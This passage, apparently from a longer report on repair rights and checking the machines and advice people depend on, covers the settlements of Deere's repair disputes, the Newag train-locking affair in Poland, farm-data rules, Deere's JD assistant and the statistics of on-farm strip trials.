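The FTC called the argument a pretext. It cited Deere employees who acknowledged Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance that owners and independent shops should get the same emissions repair tools as dealers. One dealer described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". The FTC and O'Reilly note that a mechanic who reprograms a part can only install the file Deere supplies and cannot see or change its code.

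Even if Deere was right about reprogramming, that would justify only part of what it withheld. A farmer can read that a fluid level is slightly low, or look up an engineer's note about a known defect, without causing more pollution.

Deere has since changed its position on restarting tractors. In *Why EPA Guidance Matters for Farmers and Equipment Owners*, the company welcomed new guidance that lets owners temporarily override a shutdown when a repair requires it, and promised to add this function to its new software for owners in March 2026. The company's product page, *Access all the tools you need*, still listed two overrides of the exhaust-treatment system among the things owners could not do, alongside software exclusions dated June 2026.

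### The memorandum, the lawsuits and the settlements

In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' organisation. According to iFixit's *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair*, Deere pledged electronic access to its tools, software and documentation. iFixit, which publishes repair guides, assumed that this would include the payload files, but the memorandum defined "software" as Customer Service ADVISOR, which cannot install them. The memorandum gave farmers no legal recourse, and O'Reilly notes that a manufacturer could leave such an agreement with as little as 15 days' notice. Colorado passed a repair law the same year, but in 2025 the FTC alleged that Deere was still offering Colorado owners the same limited program as owners elsewhere.

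The FTC sued Deere in January 2025. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the chairman, voted against filing. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) says the suit disrupted settlement talks that could have helped farmers sooner.

On 31 July 2025 Deere launched Operations Center PRO Service, which lets owners install software on most replacement parts themselves. John Deere (2025) also promised repair information filtered by model and year. The new program was much cheaper for small farms. AgWeb's *John Deere PRO Service* gives the price as $195 a year per machine, so a farmer with five machines would pay $975 instead of $3,160. Independent mechanics pay $5,995.

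Farmers had brought their own class action in 2022, which Deere settled in April 2026 for $99 million. John Deere's *Deere & Company Reaches Settlement in Repair Services Antitrust Litigation* (2026) emphasizes that there was no finding of wrongdoing. The money is for people who had paid dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 2018. Deere also agreed to provide digital repair tools for ten years.

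Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a press report that the plaintiffs would recover 26 to 53 per cent of their overcharges under the $99 million settlement, compared with a more typical 5 to 15 per cent. If those percentages refer to the whole $99 million, the overcharges were between about $190 million and $380 million. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* puts the amount left after legal fees at about $79 million, or roughly $395 for each of more than 200,000 farmers. The repair advocate Willie Cade told 404 Media that this was a small fraction of what the farmers could have won at trial. American antitrust law triples court-awarded damages, which may explain much of the difference between Cade's assessment and the press report's.

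Cade also objected that "the claims process depends on labor-hour data only Deere holds". Farmers who kept every invoice may be able to reconstruct some of this data, but others seeking compensation for restricted information would have to trust Deere's records, which they cannot check. Wilson Farms, one of the plaintiffs, argued in a 53-page filing that the settlement would stop farmers from collectively challenging Deere's repair practices for a generation.

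The FTC's own settlement, which followed on 8 July 2026, pays farmers nothing but has stricter repair terms. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics repair resources equivalent to its dealers', for ten years and on "fair and reasonable terms". The order lists seven factors for assessing those terms, including what dealers pay and what owners can afford. Deere has until 31 December 2026 to provide some functions, such as repairs without an internet connection and most of the engineers' solutions. Owners of a limited number of models with another company's engines have to wait for that company's approval.

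Deere must provide a new tool to owners once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Ferguson reasons that a tool used so widely is past the pilot stage. However, Deere could keep a tool exclusive to dealers by supplying it to slightly fewer than half of those locations.

Dealers must not retaliate against owners who do their own repairs. Deere must instruct dealers to "actively and aggressively promote" PRO Service, the same words their contract uses for parts. Deere must also report regularly to the FTC and the states, with enough documentation for them to check its compliance independently.

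The order gives owners most of what they need to check a diagnosis, but less help with checking a bill. It allows Deere to withhold "dealer business resources", such as cost estimation software. An owner will be able to confirm that a control unit has failed, but will still not know how many hours Deere's own system allows for replacing it.

Neither settlement was final according to the latest available sources. Farm Action's guide for farmers, *John Deere Settlement* (2026), described the class settlement as proposed on 9 September 2026. The FTC listed its case as pending in late July, and the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* notes that the order needs the court's approval. Deere promised to comply with the order while the judge decides, so owners could benefit before it is approved. The class settlement does not waive the FTC's claims, and the FTC's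 order does not affect private claims.

### Have owners lost the skill?

Deere's new software, PRO Service, had about a thousand daily users after a year, by the company's own count, according to a WIRED report that Tsai quotes. The report compares this with about 1.8 million American farms. The FTC's figure for Deere machines in the country is also 1.8 million, so there is about one daily user for every 1,800 farms or machines. If farmers had simply lacked access, one might expect them to have taken up the software faster.

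This understates uptake, because people don't open a repair tool every day. If a typical subscriber used it on 20 days a year, a thousand daily users would mean about 18,000 subscribers. Many farms also have no Deere machine that needs the tool. Software installations may be a fairer yardstick. The FTC counted 1.8 million worldwide in the year to June 2023, or about 4,900 a day. A thousand daily users is still small by comparison, especially as some only want to read a code or a manual.

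Price does little to explain why owners go without PRO Service, since a year's licence for one machine costs about as much as an hour of a dealer's time. It better explains why they went without the old program. A Deere employee had predicted that the old program's price would be "cost prohibitive for nearly all customers", but that Deere could then no longer "be accused of not making it available". Independent mechanics pay far more than owners for PRO Service and may still find it expensive.

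Lack of awareness seems more plausible. According to WIRED, Deere was struggling to make customers aware the service existed. In its first year, the tool also didn't yet give owners most of the engineers' solutions, and someone with a problem Deere hadn't seen before would still have to wait for the company to investigate it.

Other farmers may be happy with their dealers. AgWeb spoke to one who had chosen Deere for the dealer's support. A farmer in the middle of harvest might reasonably pay $200 an hour to someone who repairs tractors every day. We can infer little from that choice about whether the farmer could have done the repair.

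Deere's figures are evidence against a general loss of repair skill. According to its 2022 fact sheet, many dealers sell more than half of their stocked parts over the counter, to owners and independent mechanics who do the repairs themselves. Deere was arguing in the fact sheet that no repair law was needed, and the parts presumably include many filters and blades. But the FTC's evidence also supports the point. A consultant to Deere observed that dealers' share of repair work was even smaller than Deere's share of spending on parts.

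The fact sheet also claims that less than 2 per cent of repairs require reprogramming, and that only about 25 of the more than 5,000 parts in Deere's latest combine need it. That would help to explain the low uptake, because most owners would rarely need the function that made PRO Service new. The 2 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the FTC's count of installations unless most of those were routine updates or belonged to repairs that needed several installations. If each had been a separate repair, the figure would imply at least 90 million repairs a year. Even if locked repairs are rare, one can stop a harvest, and an owner who cannot tell which faults are locked has to allow for the possibility every time.

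Owners and independent mechanics have therefore probably kept much of their mechanical skill, but most of them never had the chance to learn electronic diagnosis with the full software. The people who did were the dealers' technicians and farmers who hacked their own tractors. Many independent mechanics are former dealer technicians, and one dealer complained that the more Deere helped independents, the more technicians would leave to join them. Technicians who left may have spread the skill more effectively than the customer software did.

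The FTC's order should make the explanations easier to separate. Deere must write to its recent customers about PRO Service within 30 days of the judge signing the order, and its reports to the FTC must list every licence it sells. If the letters go out and the missing functions are added at different times, a jump in sales after the letters would suggest that farmers had not heard of the tool, and a jump after the functions are added would suggest that it had not been good enough. If neither makes much difference, the most likely remaining explanations are that farmers are content with their dealers or don't know how to use the software. Sales figures can't separate those two, but a researcher could do so by giving farmers PRO Service and a tractor with a planted fault, then testing them again after a season of practice.

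## Polish Newag trains: faults the operators could not explain

Deere's customers knew that they lacked the dealer's software, but several Polish railways had trains that would not start and did not know that software might be the cause. Security researchers later concluded that someone had programmed the trains to lock when a competitor of the manufacturer, Newag, serviced them. Newag denies doing so and has sued the researchers.

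### An overhaul that stranded the trains

In 2017 Newag delivered 11 electric trains from its Impuls family to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. These trains need a major overhaul after a million kilometres, and in 2021 the railway invited bids for the work. Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), which gives the company's side of the dispute, lists three bidders: Newag itself, a workshop in Mińsk Mazowiecki, and an independent company called Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). SPS won on price, the only criterion, and had 60 working days to overhaul each train.

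By April 2022 SPS had missed the deadline because it could not get the overhauled trains to start. The railway asked Newag to help with one train, and SPS asked Newag for a quote to start another. Newag wanted the train brought to its factory in Nowy Sącz. SPS wanted Newag's technicians to come to the workshop, because it had asked for a court-appointed expert to inspect the trains there. Meanwhile the railway had to change its timetable. According to Rolling Stock World, SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than PLN 2 million (about €0.5 million).

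### Why a lock looked like bad workmanship

At first, SPS appeared to be at fault. The trains had run before the overhaul but would not run afterward, and Newag could get them going again for a fee. The documentation was about 20,000 pages long, but according to RAILTARGET it did not mention the "safety system" that had supposedly stopped the trains. A railway that could not examine the control software might reasonably conclude that SPS, the cheapest bidder, had broken something, and Newag gave the same explanation.

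Two more trains then cast doubt on that explanation, because they stopped working with exactly the same symptoms without ever having reached the workshop. According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, they were waiting for space at SPS, whose storage was full of locked trains. Newag's own chronology confirms that in June 2022 the railway reported faults that had appeared on two trains before they went for the overhaul.

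The comparison with these trains made it unlikely that SPS's work was to blame, but it did not prove that anyone had locked the trains deliberately, because a design defect that appeared after a million kilometres could also have stopped them. Evidence from Koleje Mazowieckie, the regional railway around Warsaw, has the same limit. Its director of operations told a parliamentary meeting in 2024 that the railway ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with the Impuls trains.

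Newag repaired the two trains without revealing what it had fixed. When a journalist later asked how its technicians unlocked trains, the company said they had been "restoring integrity of these systems". The railway could not rely on the train's own diagnostics either, because the software could display false fault messages, according to the researchers.

### What Dragon Sector reported

In a last effort to start the trains, someone at SPS searched the web for "Polish Hacker", as Gizmodo tells it, and found Dragon Sector, a group of security specialists. INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* names the three members who took the job as Jakub Stępniewicz, Sergiusz Bazański and Michał Kowalczyk. After two months of analysis they got the trains running. They reported that the control software contained undocumented code that stopped a train under certain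 conditions, which differed from one batch of trains to another:

- An early version locked any train that had stood still for ten days. A later version waited 21 days.
- Some versions checked whether the train's GPS position was in an area that contained an independent workshop.
- One train locked itself on fixed dates, from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January.
- Some versions reacted to replacement parts whose serial numbers the manufacturer had not approved.

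The ten-day rule would explain why SPS looked guilty, because a train in for a long overhaul stands still for weeks. It would also explain why two trains stopped working while waiting for a place. The GPS rule misfired at Mińsk Mazowiecki station, where one batch of trains shut down while passing through and left passengers stranded. An ordinary defect is unlikely to depend on the map coordinates of competitors' workshops. *Newag admits*, an article by Woźniak first published by the Polish outlet OKO.press, reports that the fixed dates matched an overhaul that an independent yard had planned for November 2021.

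Dragon Sector examined 29 trains belonging to several operators and found locks in 24 of them. SPS had hired the group and had a strong interest in someone else being at fault, and the railway was no better able to judge the hackers' work than the mechanics'. Poland's national computer emergency response team, however, considered the conclusions trustworthy. A non-expert could also check the claim about fixed dates, and Rolling Stock World reports that several trains failed to start after 21 November 2022 for no apparent reason.

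The findings became public on 5 December 2023, when two Polish news sites reported them and the researchers spoke at a conference in Warsaw. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* covered the story in English the same month, and the researchers gave a more technical talk in Hamburg. According to Newag, the railway, the rail regulator and the competition authority had already had a report on the analysis since 2022.

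### Newag's denial and counter-claims

Newag says it never installed anything meant to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It also says it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5 per cent of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation it relies on to sell new trains. But 5 per cent of its 2020 revenue would be about PLN 66 million, and Kowalczyk told iFixit that Newag had been charging around €25,000 per unlock. A breakdown in a competitor's workshop also mostly hurts the competitor's reputation, as long as nobody knows the cause.

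Newag's criticism of how SPS and the railway handled the contract is stronger. Newag argues that a major overhaul requires software and a licence as well as the maintenance manual. SPS didn't ask the railway for the software until April 2022, after the deadline had passed, and the railway had never bought any. Newag says that neither of them asked it for a licence, and that the rail regulator had repeatedly told operators to settle such matters in their purchase contracts. This could explain why SPS couldn't diagnose the trains, but not why trains that SPS had never touched also stopped.

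Newag also accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to other trains, and says a court confirmed the problem with the discs. In June 2022 Newag reported to prosecutors that someone had tampered with a train's event recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. SPS denied at the time that it had interfered with the train's software. If Newag is right about the parts, the railway had reason to distrust its workshop as well as the manufacturer, and could not check the work of either.

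Radio Kraków quotes Newag as complaining that nobody had presented any evidence that the company installed the locking code. In December 2023 Newag suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, and its spokesman later passed on a theory that Dragon Sector's changes had made the trains "go crazy". Yet Newag states in its copyright suit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. Woźniak points out that the group therefore cannot have added the locks.

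Someone other than Newag could still have added the locking code. The strongest evidence against this comes from two trains that Newag repaired in 2022. Dragon Sector examined them afterwards and found that the ten-day limit had been changed to 21 days and a GPS check had been added. We have only the researchers' word for this, and Newag's spokesman says the company's source code contains no locking function. A court-appointed expert could test both claims by comparing the code in Newag's archive with the software on the trains, provided the archive is complete.

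### Lawsuits and official inquiries

SPS complained to the competition authority, UOKiK, in July 2022. According to Newag, UOKiK declined to open a case that year because it considered the matter a civil dispute caused by the railway's failure to secure access to the control system. After the findings became public, Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare* reported that UOKiK was investigating Newag.

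The Internal Security Agency also notified prosecutors in Nowy Sącz, but accounts differ on when and why. Newag dates the notification to October 2023 and says it resulted from the company's own complaint about tampering. Others date it to October 2022 and describe it as a case against Newag. The regional prosecutor's office in Kraków later took over the investigation, which concerns possible fraud and interference with important computer data. In July 2024, Rolling Stock World described both the antitrust authority and the prosecutors as involved. Neither is known to have announced a result.

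Newag has brought two lawsuits against SPS and the three researchers. It is demanding about PLN 6.5 million in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and PLN 5.1 million in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The Warsaw case opened in August 2024, when the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages. Both suits were still open as of the latest available report, from July 2025.

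Much of the copyright case depends on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court decided that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors, and that correcting an error can include disabling a function. Newag argues that neither the railway nor anyone working for it had lawfully acquired the control software, and that the researchers corrected no error because they got the trains running without changing the program. Woźniak compares this second argument to telling someone who fixed a car by tightening one screw that they had no need to understand the engine.

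In June 2025 another three Impuls trains locked up. iFixit reports that Newag at first refused to unlock them and then relented.

### What it took to hire the missing skill

Neither the railway nor its workshop could read control software, but hired experts gave them a credible explanation of the faults in two months. A buyer can therefore regain the ability to evaluate a machine without learning to read its software. But the railway paid Newag, which was cheaper, instead of starting the investigation itself. Newag's chronology lists five trains that the railway ordered it to diagnose in 2022. At Kowalczyk's figure of €25,000 each, the diagnoses would have cost €125,000, a quarter of the penalty SPS faced.

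If the analysis cost PLN 200,000 (an invented figure), hiring the experts was worthwhile for SPS as long as they had more than a 10 per cent chance of success, because SPS stood to lose PLN 2 million. A railway with a single locked train would have saved only about PLN 100,000, so it would have lost money even if success had been certain. At least five operators had Impuls trains with the same trouble and could have shared the cost, but each could also wait for someone else to pay.

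The lawsuits change this calculation. Newag is claiming about PLN 11.6 million in total. If SPS had foreseen the claims and expected to bear them alone, hiring the experts would not have been worthwhile if the chance of losing both suits in full was above 16 per cent. This leaves out the overhaul contracts that SPS could win by clearing its name, and the position of the three researchers, who had much less to gain than SPS and whom Newag is suing personally. Specialists who have followed the case may ask for a higher fee or a promise to cover their legal costs.

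SPS was lucky as well. It found capable people through a web search, and trains it had never worked on broke down in time to support its account. The fault was also impossible to overlook. If the software had made the trains use more electricity or wear out their brakes sooner, SPS would have faced no penalty and had no reason to call anyone. A standing contract with an outside tester, like the one in the compressor example, would depend less on luck.

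An operator could avoid disputes between workshop and manufacturer by buying maintenance together with the train, as many airlines do with their engines. But it would then have no independent workshop with a reason to investigate the manufacturer.

Some large customers still buy from Newag despite the affair. *PKP Intercity kupują lokomotywy od Newagu. Będą jeździć nie tylko w Polsce* (Kapczyńska, 2026) reported in September that Poland's main long-distance operator had ordered 32 Newag locomotives. The following month, *Kontrakt Newagu z województwem pomorskim wzrośnie do 159,7 mln zł* (Druś, 2026) reported that the Pomeranian region had ordered two more electric trains. These buyers may believe Newag's denial, or they may have written better contracts.

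At least one Polish buyer is now asking for the access that Koleje Dolnośląskie lacked. A tender notice on TED (2026), the EU's procurement site, requires the contractor to hand over administrator credentials for the vehicles' software so that the buyer can repair, service and modify the vehicles itself. Such terms can be contentious. In December 2025, the regional railway of Małopolska invited bids to overhaul its Impuls trains, and Newag appealed against the tender specification. Newag withdrew the appeal in February, and the ruling by Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza (2026), the procurement appeals chamber, does not record which terms the company had objected to. Administrator credentials would have spared SPS much of its difficulty, but it would still have needed someone who could understand the software.

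## Farm data: owning records and being able to use them

The Polish railways could not get the records they needed to understand their trains. Grain farmers usually have better access. A modern combine harvester logs the yield every second or so as it crosses a field, and its owner can download the log. Companies use the same logs to recommend seed and fertiliser. But a farmer can own the log, read all of it, and still be unable to tell whether the recommendation was good.

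### From the combine's sensor to a recommendation

A combine does not weigh the grain from each patch of ground. In a typical design the grain strikes a plate on its way to the tank, and the force on the plate indicates how much is flowing. The monitor in the cab then calculates

yield = grain flow ÷ (speed × cutting width)

A combine that cuts a 30-foot strip at 4 miles an hour covers about 0.004 acres a second. If 45 pounds of corn (0.8 bushels) hits the plate in that second, the yield is about 200 bushels an acre. The software also corrects for moisture and for the several seconds the grain takes to reach the sensor after the combine cuts the plants.

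The sensor needs calibration, so the driver weighs a few loads on a scale and enters the true weights. A 5 per cent overestimate would turn 200 bushels into 210, which could ruin a comparison between two years. The same error matters little when comparing neighbouring strips harvested on the same day, because it inflates both, so a true difference of 3 bushels would appear as 3.15.

The table follows the record on a Deere combine connected to Operations Center, the company's online platform for managing a farm. It draws on how a yield monitor usually works and on the data statement John Deere (2026) updated in April.

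| Stage | Who can see the data | Who can alter or export it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The driver, on the cab display | The driver can alter settings such as the cutting width |
| Calibration | The driver | The driver enters the weights, and the monitor rescales its readings |
| Deere's cloud | The farmer, Deere, its suppliers and, unless the farmer blocks them, dealers | The farmer can export files and ask Deere to correct or delete data |
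| Yield map | The farmer and anyone the farmer admits | Whoever cleans the data can remove odd readings, and the farmer can export the map |
| Recommendation | The farmer and the adviser | The farmer can change or export the rates, but often cannot see the formula |

A farm has to remove dealers' remote access separately for each machine. If Deere's finance arm lent the money for a combine, the loan agreement may let it keep collecting machine data after the farmer has turned collection off. Deere may also use customers' data to develop products, pool it with other farms' data once it is anonymous, and tailor its marketing to what a farm does.

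Two agronomists can produce different yield maps from one log, depending on which readings they discard. There is even more room for judgement in the next step, when software or an adviser combines the map with soil tests, weather and prices to write a prescription, a file that sets how much the planter or spreader applies at each spot. Deere promises in its statement to use customers' prescriptions only to support them or to comply with the law. A farmer can open the file and see 160 pounds of nitrogen here and 190 there, but can't learn from it what the crop would have yielded with 140 pounds.

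### What the rules give the farmer

Rules about farm data mix up ownership, access and portability. Ownership determines who may sell the data or withhold it from others. Access lets the farmer see it, and portability lets a rival company or an independent adviser receive it in a usable form. A farmer can have all three and still be unable to interpret the data.

The oldest of the current schemes is voluntary. MachineFinder dates the scheme's principles to 2014, when the American Farm Bureau Federation drew them up with companies including Deere. They cover control, transparency, portability and security. Under the resulting certification, Ag Data Transparent, a company answers standard questions about its contracts and explains its answers. In 2018, John Deere became the first equipment manufacturer to obtain it. One question on Ag Data Transparent's *John Deere* page is whether the company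 gets the customer's consent before giving other companies access, and Deere's explanation refers to the permissions customers set in their accounts. The page is easier to read than a contract, but a farmer who reads only the page could miss that dealers have access by default.

Nebraska was the first American state to legislate on who owns farm data. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 April, makes the farmer the owner of data from the farm's land and equipment. A company may use the data to provide services but may not sell it without written consent, which it must request separately from its general terms. According to BCLP's *Nebraska Enacts First of Its Kind Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, most of the act took effect on 17 July. From 1 January 2027, new contracts must state the ban on selling.

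The act gives farmers less help in checking advice. It does not expressly require a company to export anything. Its definition of farm data leaves out "derived data", which includes agronomic insights, reports and predictive models, and its list of permitted services includes training the company's own algorithms. So a company can use a farmer's yields to improve a model that the farmer has no right to inspect. The boundary between farm data and derived data is also unclear, because the act lists a "prescription" among the data the farmer owns, but a prescription that software computes from a yield map looks very much like derived data.

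Only the state's attorney general, not farmers, can sue under the act, for $1,000 per violation. A company that lacks the contract clause or adequate security avoids the penalty if it fixes the problem within 45 days of a warning. The National Agricultural Law Center describes bills in two other states that would go further. Missouri's would give farmers a share of transformed data in proportion to what they contributed, and Iowa's would give them full ownership of it. Neither bill had become law when the center wrote. Full ownership seems hard to apply to a model trained on data from ten thousand farms.

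The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers access to data rather than ownership. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer must give users the data it can readily obtain from their machines, free of charge, along with the metadata needed to interpret it. The data must be machine-readable and of the same quality as the manufacturer's own. If the user asks, the manufacturer must also send the data to a third party. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new connected products so that users can access the data by default.

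According to Deere's statement, a European customer's machine typically collects between 50 and 200 measurements, some of them every second. The customer can get much of this data through Operations Center or its programming interfaces, and has to fill in a request form for the rest.

The Data Act also has gaps. It covers raw and lightly processed readings, such as flow rate, position and speed, but excludes information that a company derives with complex proprietary algorithms. It therefore probably covers a yield figure but not a fertiliser recommendation. Manufacturers can sometimes withhold trade secrets. To help people interpret data, the preamble encourages authorities to promote "data literacy", which is much weaker than granting a right.

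A manufacturer that sees yields, fuel use and engine hours can estimate how profitable a farm is and how soon it will need a new combine. Article 4(13) bans using the data for insights into a user's finances, assets or production methods when those insights "could undermine the commercial position of that user" in the markets where the user is active. The Next Web's *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant that answers questions* leaves out that condition. The grain market clearly counts, so a manufacturer could not use the data to help a grain buyer bargain the farm down. It is less certain whether the ban covers quoting a prosperous farm a higher price for its next combine, and the farmer would have trouble finding out that it had happened.

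In September 2026 Deere published ten principles of its own. John Deere's *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call* says that farmers control their data and can stop its flow to third parties at any time, and that Deere does not sell the data or use it to speculate on crop prices. The Next Web points out that none of the principles corresponds to Article 4(13). Nebraska's main prohibition, by contrast, is on something Deere says it doesn't do.

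| | Ag Data Transparent | Nebraska's act | EU Data Act | Deere's ten principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary certification | State law | EU law | Company promise |
| Ownership | Principle of control | Farmer owns the data | Gives rights to use data, not title | Farmer "controls" the data |
| Access and export | Principle of portability | No express duty | Free, at the manufacturer's own quality | Not among the ten, though the software allows export |
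| Transfer to others | Company explains how it gets consent | Farmer can authorise it | Manufacturer must do it on request | Farmer chooses the recipients |
| Insights and models | Covered only as far as the contract does | Excluded | Excluded unless agreed | "Decision-making insights", with no right to inspect a model |

The European column may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on a package of changes to data rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects the proposals to strengthen the rights of manufacturers that hold device data (*EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*). Parliament will probably not fix its own position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

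### An assistant that reads the records

Most farmers are not data analysts, so Deere introduced an AI assistant called JD on 1 September 2026. A farmer can ask JD in plain language how this year's fuel use compares with the last three years, or which sprayer operator covers the most acres an hour. It is free and, according to Oitzman's *From spreadsheets to AI* (2026), uses only that farm's historical data. Deere planned a wide release for mid-November, after early access for some American customers, according to *約翰迪爾推 AI 助理 JD 整合農場數據助農民精準耕作* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

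JD could help farmers a lot with interpreting their data. Complex analyses that used to take weeks can now take minutes, according to 商傳媒. When data are missing, the assistant is supposed to ask for them instead of guessing. Farmers can also check some answers themselves. Acres per hour, for example, is simple arithmetic that anyone who exports the log can repeat in a spreadsheet.

Other questions can't be answered by arithmetic alone. One of Deere's examples is how singulation (how reliably the planter drops seeds one at a time) compared across fields, and what impact it had on yield. Suppose the field with the best singulation yielded 12 bushels more than the field with the worst. It may also have had better soil or been planted a week earlier. JD can report the difference correctly, but the farm's records may not contain enough information to determine how much of it the planter caused.

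Katya Kheistver of OneSoil, a farm-software company, observed that farmers come to trust such a tool by checking whether its answers match reality. This is a sensible test, but it works best for questions whose answers the farmer already knows, so a tool could get every fuel comparison right and still give poor advice about nitrogen.

Deere will not name the language model that the JD assistant runs on and reserves the right to replace it, so a farmer who spent the spring testing JD's answers could be relying on a different model by harvest. A Deere product manager told Oitzman that most customers "don't even know what an LLM is, nor do they care", which is probably true. Deere's chief technology officer cited Iowa State University as an independent source of testing. That would be more practical than having each farm test the tool, provided somebody repeats the tests when the model changes.

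Deere has nearly 35 per cent of American farm machinery sales, by Farm Action's estimate. Cross (2026), in *John Deere dominates farm machinery*, asks whether relying on the company to interpret farm data as well could strengthen that position. Operations Center accepts data from other makers' machines, but the company that sells the planter would also be telling the farmer whether it needs an upgrade. There is no evidence that JD's answers favour Deere's products, but a farmer with data from only one farm would struggle to tell if they did.

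### Why a farmer's own trial usually misses the gain

A farmer can create the comparison that the farm's records lack by dividing a field into pairs of neighbouring strips. The two strips in each pair have the same weather and mostly the same soil. The farmer tosses a coin to decide which strip follows the recommendation and which gets the usual rate, then harvests them separately and compares the results.

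Suppose the advice really is worth 3 bushels an acre. Patches of clay, wheel tracks and hungry deer make the difference between two strips vary from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 6 bushels. The number of pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, at the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 ÷ 3)² ≈ 32

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. With fewer pairs, the chance falls quickly:

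| Pairs of strips | Smallest average gain that counts as significant (bushels) | Chance of detecting the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 | 29% |
| 16 | 2.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 2.1 | 81% |
| 64 | 1.5 | 98% |

These figures assume the standard deviation is known. A farmer who has to estimate it from the same strips would need about 34 pairs, and a trial with eight pairs would succeed less than a quarter of the time.

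A careful farmer with eight pairs will therefore usually conclude that good advice made no clear difference. A farmer who does get a significant result will overestimate the benefit by at least 40 per cent, because the true gain is 3 bushels and, with eight pairs, only a measured gain above 4.2 bushels is significant.

At $4 a bushel, a gain of 3 bushels an acre is worth $12,000 a year on a thousand acres. If the advice costs $5 an acre, it is a bargain at that gain but loses money if the true gain is 1 bushel. Eight pairs of strips aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. The farmer could repeat the trial for four years to reach 32 pairs, but by then the provider may have changed the software.

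Pooling solves much of this. Suppose many farms run eight pairs each, and the true gain varies between farms with a standard deviation of 4 bushels around an average of 3. About 18 farms would then be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average gain. But that average would not show whether the advice helped a particular farm. The advice would reduce yields on nearly a quarter of farms even though it works on average, and those farmers would have good reason to complain.

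The provider often already holds data from many farms. Deere's terms let it combine customers' anonymised data, whereas no single customer can see the other farms' data. Even a large pool is not a fair test of the recommendations, because farmers who follow them may also have better land or newer planters. For a fair test, the provider would have to vary its advice at random. This would be easy, since the software that writes a prescription can include test strips in it, but a company that sells recommendations has little reason to publish a disappointing result.

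Farmers can also pool their data themselves. In Europe, each farmer could instruct the manufacturer to send the data to the same university or cooperative. In Nebraska, they would depend on whatever export functions the provider offers. Portability may be more useful for pooling data than for switching suppliers.

### Independent tests of nitrogen advice

Nitrogen rates for corn are among the most thoroughly tested recommendations. For *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance across eight US midwest corn belt states*, Ransom, Kitchen, Camberato and colleagues (2020) ran trials at 49 sites over three seasons. At each site they grew corn at eight nitrogen rates and worked out the most profitable rate, above which extra fertiliser would cost more than it earned. They compared this rate with the recommendations of 31 publicly available tools, including soil tests, crop models and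 sensors that measure light reflected from the leaves.

Only 10 of the 31 tools gave nitrogen recommendations that reliably rose and fell with the best rate, and even those explained at most a fifth of the variation between sites. No tool worked everywhere. Yet all but one were about as profitable as the best rate. Profit changes slowly near that rate because a farmer who applies too much nitrogen pays for more fertiliser but loses little or no corn.

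This makes poor nitrogen advice very hard to notice in a farm's accounts. Two tools can recommend very different rates and leave the farmer about equally well off. Much of the harm falls on other people, through nitrogen that washes into rivers and groundwater. One of the simplest approaches, a regional average that universities calculate from many past trials, was among those that came close to the best rates on some measures. A public pool of results can evidently compete with more elaborate tools.

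The researchers who built a tool may get better results from it. *Adapt-N Outperforms Grower-Selected Nitrogen Rates in Northeast and Midwestern United States Strip Trials* (Sela, van Es, Moebius-Clune and colleagues, 2016) reports on 113 trials of Adapt-N, a nitrogen program that Cornell University developed and licensed for commercial sale, on farms in New York and Iowa. In these trials, the program recommended less nitrogen than the farmers normally used, with no significant loss of yield, and raised profit by an average of $65 a hectare, or about $26 an acre.

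So many trials on working farms are much stronger evidence than a testimonial. But the program's developers were among the authors, and the trials compared the program with what the farmers had been doing. If those farmers were applying too much, following the free regional average might have saved them a similar amount. A farmer deciding whether to pay for the program also needs a comparison with that average.

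Trial networks let farmers choose what to compare. Practical Farmers of Iowa, a membership organisation, has coordinated research on its members' farms since 1987. The farmers propose the questions and run the test strips, so they share the work of finding out what is profitable. A network testing a commercial tool that changes every year would have to organise its trials quickly enough to publish the results while they still applied.

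### Does digital farming make farmers less skilled?

The clearest case of deskilling in farming long predates the yield monitor. In *Farmers Deskilled* (1993), the historian Deborah Fitzgerald describes how American farmers used to choose next year's seed corn from their own harvest, judging the ears by eye. Hybrid seed ended this practice because it loses much of its vigour when replanted, so farmers had to buy new seed every year. They could not tell a hybrid's parentage by looking at it, and came to depend on seed companies for a judgement they had once made themselves.

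Most of these farmers were better off, because hybrids yielded more. They also got a substitute for the judgement they had lost. State universities grow competing varieties side by side and publish the yields, so a farmer can choose seed without knowing how to breed corn. Digital recommendations get less of this kind of testing.

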